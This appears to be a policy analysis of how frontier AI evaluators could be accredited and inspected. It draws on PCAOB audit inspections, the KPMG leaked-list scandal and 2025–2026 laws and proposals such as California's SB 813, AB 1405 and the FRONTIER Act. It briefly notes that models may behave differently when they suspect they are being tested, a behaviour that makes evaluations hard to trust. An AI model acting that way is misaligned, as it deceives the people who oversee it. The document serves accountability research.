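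Inspectors concentrate on the harder parts of an audit, reading the working papers and interviewing the people who did the work. If they still suspect a deficiency after discussing it with the firm, they put it in writing and the firm can reply. In one Deloitte audit, they found that the firm had not tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices behind some of the client's revenue, and had used too small a sample for one business unit. Such a finding means that the auditor had not done enough to know whether the client's accounts were right, though they may have been. Fenwick could get a similar finding for running too few tasks or never checking its grader.

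Inspectors also look at independence. Deloitte's report mentions breaches involving unpaid fees and financial and employment relationships. Firms find some of these breaches through their own monitoring and report them to the board.

The published report names the audit firm but identifies its clients only by letter and, usually, industry. Criticisms of the firm's quality control stay secret for 12 months, and the board publishes them only if the firm has not fixed the problems by then. It released two such expanded reports in September 2026 (PCAOB, 2026). The chance to keep criticisms secret gives firms a good reason to fix problems quickly, but clients don't learn about the problems during that year. Three months would be more sensible for AI evaluators, since a developer may have replaced the model within a year.

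The board can fine firms, bar individuals and revoke a firm's registration, which stops it from auditing listed companies. In 2024 the board fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million over widespread cheating on internal training tests.

Most of the board's money comes from a fee on listed companies and brokers, as PolicyRisk summarises. An audit firm therefore cannot put pressure on its inspector by withholding payment. The 2026 budget of $362 million is roughly $400,000 for each of the about 900 audits, including brokers' audits, that staff inspected in 2024. The budget also pays for writing standards and enforcement. At $400,000 per review, reviewing three engagements a year at each of ten AI evaluators would cost about $12 million annually.

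### Research on whether audits improve

Some foreign governments refused to let the board inspect their auditors, even when those auditors' clients had shares listed in the United States. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* compares auditors open to inspection with those that were not. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients manipulated reported earnings less. The two groups of auditors showed no observable difference before inspections began, though countries that bar inspectors may differ in other ways. The effect also appeared in countries that already had their own audit regulator.

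*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* finds that when inspectors reported more deficiencies in internal control audits, auditors went on to issue more adverse opinions on the controls of clients whose accounts contained misstatements at the time. Those clients deserved the adverse opinions, so the finding partly addresses the worry that auditors might respond to inspection by criticising every client more, just to look strict. Audit fees also rose, presumably because the extra work cost money.

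The benefits of inspection seem to extend to audits the board does not inspect. Shroff, in *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility*, studied companies outside the United States that were not subject to the board's rules but used an auditor it had inspected. Their reporting improved after the inspection, which suggests that audit firms change how they work in general. Investors also began to react more strongly to companies' earnings news once public oversight of auditors started.

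Auditors face pressure from lawsuits as well as inspections. *Do PCAOB Inspections Change the Effect of Litigation Risk on Audit Quality?* uses 34,559 yearly observations of audit clients from 2005 to 2019. It links both inspection findings and lawsuits to better audits, and finds that the link with lawsuits is weaker where inspectors have found more deficiencies. Inspections and lawsuits may therefore partly substitute for each other.

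These studies rely on indirect signs of audit quality because nobody can observe it directly. The evidence is still fairly good, and better than the evidence on rating agencies. Inspection apparently makes auditors somewhat more willing to issue adverse opinions and warnings about a client's survival, even though these displease the company that pays them. It is less certain that inspection would have the same effect on Fenwick, because AI evaluators lack the detailed standards that auditors have on what counts as enough evidence.

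### How KPMG got the list

KPMG had done badly in inspections and wanted better results. In 2015 it hired an official from the PCAOB's inspections staff, who brought confidential information about which KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. Another PCAOB employee, who hoped for a job at KPMG, later leaked the plans for 2016 and 2017 through a former colleague who had moved to the firm.

At the time, firms had 45 days after signing an audit to complete its file, and KPMG received the 2016 list before this period ended for some of the chosen audits. Staff went back over those audits, strengthened the working papers and in some cases did work that they should have done before signing. In early 2017 a KPMG partner who had received advance notice of an inspection reported it internally, and the firm told the regulators. In 2019 KPMG admitted the facts and paid the SEC $50 million in a settlement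 that also covered cheating on training tests.

The board's inspectors had not discovered the scheme. A leaked list is damaging because a firm can repair the few files that inspectors will read and leave the rest alone. If Fenwick knew which three of its ten reports an inspector would pick, the 17% chance of catching it, calculated earlier, could fall to almost nothing. The inspector would then publish a clean result, which would be worse than no inspection.

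The board has since cut the time for completing a file from 45 days to 14, according to Federal Register (2024). The change was part of a general update of audit standards, but it would also have left KPMG much less time to revise its files. An AI evaluator such as Fenwick could go further by sending the authority a cryptographic fingerprint of its complete file on the day it signs a report, before anyone chooses which files to inspect. The authority could then detect any later change to the file.

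A fingerprint would not reveal records that were false from the start. B F Borgers was one of the firms the board inspected every year. In May 2024 the SEC accused it of copying working papers from earlier audits, changing the dates and presenting them as new work. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and to stop practising before the SEC. PCAOB inspectors are poorly placed to catch this kind of fraud because they see only what the auditor kept and what the client published, and have no direct access to the client's managers or books.

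### Falling deficiency rates and a weaker board

The share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies rose from 29% in 2020 to 34% in 2021 and 40% in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (2025). It peaked in 2023. The figures for the six largest firms come from Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*:

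| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| All inspected firms | 46% | 39% (estimate) | No figure yet |

The combined rate for the first four firms, known as the Big Four, fell from 20% to 8% in a year. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. PCAOB staff had attributed the previous year's improvement to more in-person work, better training and closer supervision.

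CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) questions the results. The earlier trend would have given a rate of 14% to 17%, and the odds of sampling luck producing so large a fall are about 1 in 14,000. The four reports were also dated over a span of nine weeks, whereas the previous year's reports all had the same date. The post suggests that firms may have persuaded the board, or less probably the SEC, to remove findings that staff had proposed. It acknowledges that this is speculation, since the process is confidential.

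A change in how inspectors chose audits could also explain a lower rate, but at Deloitte the mix of risk-based and random selections hardly changed. The lower rate could still reflect either better audits or more lenient inspection, and the published figures are not enough to tell which. An AI authority could check for growing leniency by having new inspectors re-examine a few old files every year without knowing the original results. If they found fewer problems in the same files, inspectors would have become more lenient.

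The suspicion arises partly because the board has lost much of its independence from politicians. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board and moved its work into the SEC, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC appoints the board's members and approves its budget and standards, and the SEC has since replaced all but one of the members. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025) also reported staff cuts. In August 2026 the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026).

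The board still exists at the end of 2026, but with less money and different priorities. It has approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). It has also set up five specialist enforcement units (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*).

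The change that matters most here is to inspections, which will focus more on firms' quality control systems, though inspectors will still read individual files, according to Ho (2026), in *PCAOB unveils draft strategic plan for 2026–2030, seeks public feedback*. Nobody yet knows whether inspectors will read more files or fewer. Reading fewer would be a step towards the approach that failed at Grenfell, where UKAS checked BBA's general procedures and missed the faults in its technical judgements.

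### The records an inspector of AI evaluators would need

American audit rules have a good test for adequate records. According to a text published by the SEC, an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job must be able to understand from the file what the original auditor did, when, how extensively and with what result. PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 3* explains that the law also requires firms to keep the file for at least seven years. The equivalent for Fenwick would be a file from which a stranger at another evaluator could reconstruct the test of Calder's model.

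Nobody seems to have surveyed what AI evaluators keep, so the last column here is partly an inference from how they work:

| Record | What an inspector could check | The problem today |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of every run, including failures | Whether the report left out alarming results | Developers often show outsiders only a summary of the model's reasoning |
| The exact model, with its filters and settings | Whether a repeated test gives the same result | Only the developer has it, and it may be an early version that never went on sale |
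| Prompts, tools and grader | How hard Fenwick tried | Fenwick has them, but may overwrite old versions |
| Drafts with the developer's comments | Which findings became milder, and why | No general rule requires anyone to keep them |
| Correspondence with the developer | Refused access, pressure, job talks | Some of it takes place in conversation or on the developer's systems |

Storage is not the obstacle. If Fenwick made 5,000 runs of 200,000 tokens each (a token is a short piece of text), the transcripts would take up about four gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The model is much larger, but Calder has to store it anyway. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but that promise does not clearly cover every test version that an evaluator saw before release. An inspector would also need the filters and settings.

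Embedded evaluators may find it hardest to keep records. Someone who works on a developer's laptop, in its office and on its chat system probably leaves most of the evidence behind when they leave. Fenwick's contract should therefore give it a sealed copy of the evidence, or require Calder to preserve one for the inspector. Kalkar and colleagues also recommend that evaluators record the model's operating environment, the outside tools it used and the human oversight around it, all of which can change a result.

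Much of this material is dangerous or commercially sensitive. An inspector would have to read it in a secure room, possibly at Calder, and would need a legal right of entry that Calder could not withdraw. Such access would be especially useful where a developer has redacted a public report, as Anthropic did with METR's October assessment. An inspector who had read the unredacted file could at least confirm that the evidence supported METR's conclusions.

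The authority should also be able to demand records directly from Calder, which PCAOB inspectors cannot do with audited companies. If Fenwick's file contained 4,600 transcripts but Calder's servers logged 5,000 runs, the inspector could ask what happened in the other 400.

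## Who would accredit frontier AI evaluators: the laws and proposals of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, legislators focused on who should approve AI evaluators and much less on who should check them afterwards. None of the American laws passed so far expressly lets an inspector compare an evaluator's files with the developer's logs. California, Illinois and Connecticut have passed relevant laws, a bill is before Congress, and the White House has a voluntary accord with developers. Several of these texts use the term "independent verification organization" (IVO) for an evaluator that a public authority has designated or licensed.

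| Instrument | Who approves | Main criteria | How long | Later checks | How approval ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | Expertise, staff, conflicts, independence | No limit set | The IVO's yearly report on itself | Under procedures due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | The same agency, by registration | Information about the auditor, a fee | No limit set, yearly fee | Possible investigation after a misconduct report | Removal for a violation |
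| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody named | Competence, no financial interest | – | None of the auditor | – |
| Connecticut pilot | Department of Consumer Protection | A plan with risks, metrics and targets | March 2031 at the latest | Yearly report, shared data | The commissioner may suspend or revoke |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Independence from the AI industry, an adequate plan | No limit set | Funding reports, records on request, repeat assessments | Mandatory revocation on six findings |
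| White House Accord | Nobody named | None known | – | None known | – |

### California's SB 813

The governor of California signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, makes the state's Government Operations Agency responsible for designating IVOs. By 1 January 2028 the agency must decide what applicants have to submit and write both the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending or ending it. The law sets no deadline for the first designation.

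An applicant will have to show its qualifications and list the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider at least whether the applicant can assess AI risks, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. Where practicable, the agency must also align its criteria with existing audit standards, so it could borrow from the ISO rules on impartiality. But SB 813 does not refer to the global recognition arrangement for accreditation, so accreditation under an ISO standard would not automatically count in California.

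IVOs may take payment from the companies they assess, at "reasonable market rates", as long as it does not depend on the results. Fenwick could meet that rule even though it depends on Calder. Calder could also still choose its evaluator, as factories chose their auditors under Gujarat's old pollution audit system.

Fenwick could find it harder to meet another criterion, which requires the agency to consider whether an IVO has "no operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. Fenwick runs tests on free computing credits from Calder, which sounds like operational dependence. A strict reading might also exclude METR's embedded work at Anthropic, which relies on the company's equipment. The agency will have to settle what the phrase covers. It will be advised by working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, who know the subject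 but will be helping to decide who may assess their employers.

SB 813 does not require the agency to inspect an IVO, and a designation has no expiry date. The only regular check is an annual report that each IVO writes about itself. The report must summarise the IVO's methods and describe any changes to its application, its governance or the funding sources that affect its independence. The IVO may redact trade secrets and other sensitive material, but must keep the unredacted report for five years. SB 813 does not expressly entitle the agency to see the unredacted version.

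Suppose the agency designates Fenwick in March 2028, when Calder supplies 15% of Fenwick's income. Fenwick files its first report in March 2029. In April it signs a large contract with Calder that raises Calder's share to 60%. The agency might not learn of this until March 2030, and its only source would be Fenwick's own report.

The grounds for suspension are better. The agency's procedures must consider misrepresentations, conflicts that impair independence, poor documentation, failure to follow appropriate standards, lapses in cybersecurity, and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's integrity or competence. An authority usually finds such problems by reading files, so the agency should make consent to inspection a condition of designation. It could do this because the statute's criteria are only a minimum and applying is voluntary. It should also require IVOs to hand over unredacted reports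 and to report promptly any large rise in the share of their income that comes from one client.

SB 813 does not require any developer to hire an IVO either. Calder might hire one for its reputation, or for some help in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence.

Earlier drafts gave approval more weight and a time limit. In one version, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies for renewable three-year terms, and courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if its model held a certificate from one of these bodies. It was sensible to drop the presumption, which would have made a lenient certificate very valuable, but probably a mistake to drop the three-year term, because renewal at least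 makes someone review the body again.

A later draft would have created a seven-member safety commission. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of that draft, quotes the California Chamber of Commerce's objection that seven people could not know enough about every field that uses AI. The chamber represents businesses that might face such standards, but its point is reasonable. The enacted law replaces the commission with an existing agency that houses the state's technology department but is not known for testing frontier models. The law appropriates no money for the work.

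### California's registry of AI auditors

SB 813's companion law, AB 1405, is compulsory but has much weaker entry requirements. From 1 January 2029, only auditors on a public registry may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit in California. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines a covered audit as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems necessary for compliance with state law. An audit of whether Calder follows its published safety framework, which California already requires of large developers, would probably count, but a test of whether its model can help with virology might not.

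To register, an auditor pays a yearly fee and supplies its contact details, any accreditations, a description of up to 500 words and a standard operating procedure. The Government Operations Agency, which also runs this registry, does not have to judge the procedure's quality.

The rules of conduct are stricter. Registered auditors may not audit their own work, or assign anyone to an audit who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months. Nobody taking part in an audit may seek or negotiate a job with the client during it. That would rule out job talks like those one METR evaluator had with Anthropic during the October 2026 assessment, if such an assessment counted as a covered audit. An earlier draft also barred auditors from joining the client for 12 months after the audit. Under the enacted law, they can apply as soon as the audit ends, so an auditor who hopes for a job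 with the client still has a motive to be lenient.

The most useful part of AB 1405 is its channel for reporting misconduct. Anyone can use it, and a registered auditor may not stop its employees from using it or retaliate against those who do. Colleagues may notice that a report has been softened when an inspector would not. But the law does not promise anonymity, and at a firm of 25 people, managers could probably guess who complained.

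After receiving a report, the agency may investigate and obtain the information it reasonably needs, but it does not have to. The law gives it no express power to investigate without a report. The Schmitt rule for Europe's medical-device certifiers has the same weakness. If the agency finds a violation, it can refer the case to the attorney general. It can also remove the auditor from the registry after giving written notice and a chance to correct or contest the finding.

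A registered auditor must update its published information within 90 days of a material change, but that information does not include its sources of income. Under this rule, Fenwick would have to report a new address but not a new financial dependence on Calder.

AB 1405 treats accountants as meeting its independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards, and the agency refers their suspected violations to the California Board of Accountancy. This avoids duplicate supervision, but it leaves a board that regulates accountancy to decide whether an accountant audited an AI developer properly.

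California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that a 2025 draft creating a registry would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year. The earlier estimate for inspecting ten evaluators was about $12 million a year. The figures are rough and cover different work, but they suggest that inspection would not cost vastly more than keeping a registry.

### Illinois and Connecticut

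Illinois's SB 315 will require audits from 1 January 2028, the same day that California's criteria for IVOs are due. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a guide for developers by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a developer of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the law's safety-framework requirements. The auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the audit's result.

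The law does not appear to give any authority the job of approving these auditors, so Calder would decide for itself whether Fenwick was competent. Fenwick could probably take the work despite its dependence on Calder, because the law allows payment and a fee is not normally a "financial interest". The audit report must disclose conflicts of interest, and the attorney general gets a redacted copy. The attorney general can seek penalties from developers for several kinds of violation, but it is unclear whether hiring a weak auditor would be one of them.

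Section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) sets up a voluntary pilot in which the Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs, starting in October 2027. Each applicant must propose which harms it will guard against, what level of risk is acceptable, and how it will measure that risk. It must also describe its staff, governance and conflict-of-interest policies.

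Letting applicants define acceptable risk has the same weakness as letting credit rating agencies choose their own methods. With only five places, the department could favour applicants with strict plans. But it would need staff who can tell which plans are strict, and the law provides no extra money for them.

Connecticut's commissioner can suspend or revoke approval on broad grounds, including an ineffective or misleading process, a lack of independence, or a verified model causing harm that reveals a material deficiency in the IVO's methods. The commissioner can also act if an IVO's continued participation "would not be in the public interest", which might cover a worrying new owner before any harm occurs. But the act does not schedule any inspections. IVOs must report yearly and share data in a form the commissioner prescribes. The commissioner could use that power to request the complete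 files of a few randomly chosen assessments, which would be a cheap form of inspection.

An earlier bill would have required a memorandum of understanding between the commissioner and each IVO, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026). The memorandum would have been a more obvious place for inspection rights, but the enacted pilot doesn't require one. The pilot ends on 31 March 2031, but the department must evaluate it by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts. By then there may be few verified models and no serious incident from which to judge the IVOs.

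### The federal FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license IVOs, under regulations due within 180 days of the bill becoming law.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, provides for two kinds of audit, which is why summaries disagree about how often audits would happen. Large frontier developers must hire a third party every year to check that they follow their own safety frameworks. This auditor does not need a licence. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years must also retain a licensed IVO, which continuously assesses whether the developer's framework and safeguards are adequate and reports at least every six months.

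The bill's licensing provisions set no expiry date for IVO licenses and schedule no inspections, though the regulations could add both. But the bill gives the Under Secretary better tools than any of the state laws do. Both the IVO and the developer must keep the unredacted report and its supporting materials for five years and show them to the Under Secretary on request. If the regulations counted server logs as supporting materials, an inspector could check whether Fenwick had left out any runs.

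The Under Secretary could also order a new assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. This would resemble the repeated pollution readings in Gujarat, especially if a different IVO did the new assessment. The bill seems to allow a different IVO, but does not require any repeat assessments. Repeating assessments only after something looked wrong would deter much less than repeating a random sample of them.

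The IVO must send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so Calder would have no formal chance to soften a report before the Under Secretary receives it. However, the text does not expressly forbid Fenwick from showing Calder a draft.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence on finding that its plan was materially misleading, that it had seriously departed from the plan, or that technology had made its methods obsolete. The same would apply on finding that a material change had compromised the IVO's independence or that it had failed to carry out its duties. The IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified were found to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make.

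That exception gives Fenwick a strong reason to report problems and should offset some of the pressure to please Calder. It might also encourage Fenwick to protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness, so that readers could not tell which ones mattered. An inspector could check for this by seeing whether Fenwick treated its recommendations as urgent in private.

To get a licence, an IVO must demonstrate independence "from the artificial intelligence industry", not just from the developer it assesses. Yet developers would choose their own IVOs and presumably pay them. Depending on how strict the Under Secretary is, licences might go only to evaluators with substantial income from elsewhere, or to anyone without shares in a developer. The bill leaves the rules on conflicts and funding to the regulations, so most of its protection against a case like Fenwick's does not exist yet.

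Other parts of the bill would weaken supervision. Licensed IVOs would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from models they assessed, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. There is a case for this immunity, because a small evaluator could never pay for a catastrophe and might not find insurance. But the French courts' rulings against TÜV show that liability can punish a negligent certifier, and the bill would remove that liability for negligent IVOs. Regular inspection would be a fair condition of the immunity.

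The timetable is also risky. Developers would have to retain an IVO within a year of the first licence being granted to an IVO that can take on a client. If six developers qualified and only one IVO had a licence, that IVO would have to produce at least 12 reports a year, and the Under Secretary would find it very hard to revoke its licence. The European medical-device reform suggests waiting until several evaluators are approved.

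It is also unclear whether the new office could do the work. The bill creates the Under Secretary in a line of its definitions, leaves the appointment to the Secretary of Commerce, and authorises no money for the office. An earlier draft would have assigned the licensing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the existing federal evaluator, and given it $100 million a year and freedom to pay technical experts more.

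The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in this area. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the ban covers third-party auditing and independent verification, and one of its targets is Illinois's SB 315. California's SB 813 and the Connecticut pilot might survive, since neither requires developers to do anything. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

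### The White House Accord and the British roadmap

Under the White House Accord, auditors will start work before any of these approval systems exists. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards due by 31 January 2027 cover the companies' internal controls, and there is no known standard for the auditors.

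Auditors hired in December may also have worked inside the largest developers for more than a year by the time California or the federal government has criteria. An authority will then be under pressure to approve them because nobody else knows the systems as well. The EU avoided that problem with its medical-device certifiers by making all of them apply again, though this caused considerable delay.

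The UK government chose a different order in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* of September 2025. It considered certifying individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting the firms that employ them. It preferred to begin with the professionals, through a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework that could later support certification or registration. It decided against starting with firms or processes mainly because the technical standards for judging them were still immature.

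This is a sensible way to build a scarce skill, and evaluators could start without a new law. But a certificate for Fenwick's lead evaluator would not limit Fenwick's dependence on Calder. A code of ethics might make the evaluator more willing to resist pressure, although auditors in many of the earlier scandals also belonged to professions with codes of ethics. Britain would still need someone to inspect the firm's accounts and contracts.

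### Four candidates for the job

Four kinds of organisation could approve and inspect AI evaluators. The ratings here are judgements, based mainly on how similar organisations have behaved elsewhere:

| | Existing accreditation bodies | Government agency or AI institute | PCAOB-style board | Evaluators' own body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | Good on procedures, weak on frontier AI | Good at an AI institute, weak at a general agency | Would have to hire it | Good |
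| Independence from developers | Good | Fair | Good, if a levy pays for it | Weak |
| Independence from government | Fairly good | Poor | Fair | Good |
| Secrecy clearance | Limited | Good | Obtainable | Limited |
| Speed | Medium | Fairly fast, once it has legal power | Slow | Fast |
| Power to sanction | Withdrawal of accreditation | Strong, if a law grants it | Strong | Expulsion |

Accreditation bodies such as ANAB and UKAS have assessors, appeal procedures and international peer review. They could check Fenwick's ownership, contracts and records fairly soon. But they would struggle to judge its technical work, as UKAS did with the certifier of Grenfell's cladding, and would have to recruit scarce experts for the task. Unless a law or Fenwick's customers required accreditation, losing it would do Fenwick little harm.

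A government AI institute could judge the tests themselves. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart run their own evaluations, and their governments can give staff security clearance to read evidence about weapons. But an institute that also accredited evaluators would be judging its competitors, which is why ISO/IEC 17011 forbids an accreditation body to do the kind of work it accredits. The British institute also helps fund METR, one of the evaluators it might accredit. The staff who accredit evaluators would therefore need to be separate from the staff who run tests, with their own budget and director.

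An institute that tests models by agreement with developers may also hesitate to upset them for fear of losing access. A minister who wants a particular model launched could pressure the people who license its evaluator. The Under Secretary in the FRONTIER Act would be exposed to such pressure because the Secretary of Commerce would appoint them.

A board like the PCAOB would have the best combination of powers, and a levy on developers could pay for it. It also has the best supporting evidence of any candidate, thanks to the research on audit inspections. But Congress would have to create it, which could take years, and the PCAOB's recent loss of members and budget shows how far politicians can weaken such a board.

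Evaluators could run a scheme themselves much sooner. The AI Evaluator Forum has already published minimum conditions for independence, and its members understand the work better than anyone outside the developers. But they have close ties to one another and to the companies they assess, and Congress stopped relying on this kind of peer review for accounting firms after Enron. An evaluators' body would be valuable for drafting standards and training people, but it should not decide whether its own members keep their licences.

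A government office seems the best choice for the next two or three years, provided it does not run evaluations itself. It could pay an accreditation body to check accounts, contracts and records, and ask an AI institute to repeat a random sample of tests. The office would still decide on suspensions, since only it would have legal power over both evaluator and developer. If the number of evaluators grows, Congress could move the work to a board whose members serve fixed terms, which would be harder for one official to influence.

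Whoever approves evaluators should probably not also pay them. The fund administrator that Kalkar and colleagues propose could be separate from the licensing body. Otherwise, an official who regretted licensing Fenwick could quietly keep it in business by giving it more work. Anthropic, an AI developer, has endorsed a similar idea. In a June 2026 framework quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it suggested exploring a licensing system for evaluators and arranging government or pooled funding for them. Those evaluators would assess Anthropic, which might prefer rules it helped to shape, but pooled funding would also reduce its leverage.

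### Approving evaluators before there are standards

Critics object that approving evaluators now would make weak evaluations look trustworthy. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures and rules of professional conduct. These groups have a reason to emphasise such gaps, because their members would bear the cost of audits. The UK government reached a similar view about accrediting firms, even though it wants the assurance industry to grow.

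The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to find, before licensing an IVO, that every element of its plan is "adequate to ensure" acceptable safeguards in the models it assesses. Nobody can honestly make that finding today for tests of how a model behaves when it suspects it is being tested. The Under Secretary might therefore license nobody, or might sign the finding anyway to get the system started, in which case the licence would imply more assurance than any evaluator could provide.

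Disclaimers may not help much. Both Californian laws require the agency to publish a statement that it is not endorsing anyone. The SEC gives a similar warning about credit rating agencies, but insurance regulators still relied too readily on registered agencies' ratings. A hospital choosing an AI model will probably remember that a state-designated organisation assessed it and forget the disclaimer.

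The usual reply is that an authority should approve evaluators in stages, starting with what an outsider can already check. It could first review Fenwick's owners, income, contracts, job negotiations, records and security, then move on to computer-security tests, and leave verdicts on whether a model is safe until last.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Brundage and colleagues, makes a compatible proposal with four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous verification that should withstand deliberate deception by the developer. It recommends the lowest level as a general baseline and the next as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Brundage leads AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, so he is not a neutral judge of whether such auditing is ready. But the levels would let an authority approve an evaluator for simpler audits without implying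 that it can do the harder ones.

Staged approval answers the objection only if an evaluator's title covers no more than what the approving body checked. "Approved for computer-security tests" is hard to misread, but "independent verification organization", the only title in SB 813, sounds like approval for everything. Since applicants must list their methods, California's agency could still designate each evaluator for named methods only and publish the list.

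Waiting for mature standards would also leave inspectors without earlier records for comparison, a drawback the critics tend to overlook. If an authority recorded Fenwick's finances in 2028, when Calder supplied 15% of its income, an inspector in 2030 could see that the share had risen to 60%. If the first examination came in 2030, the inspector would have only the 60% figure, and Fenwick could present it as normal for the industry.
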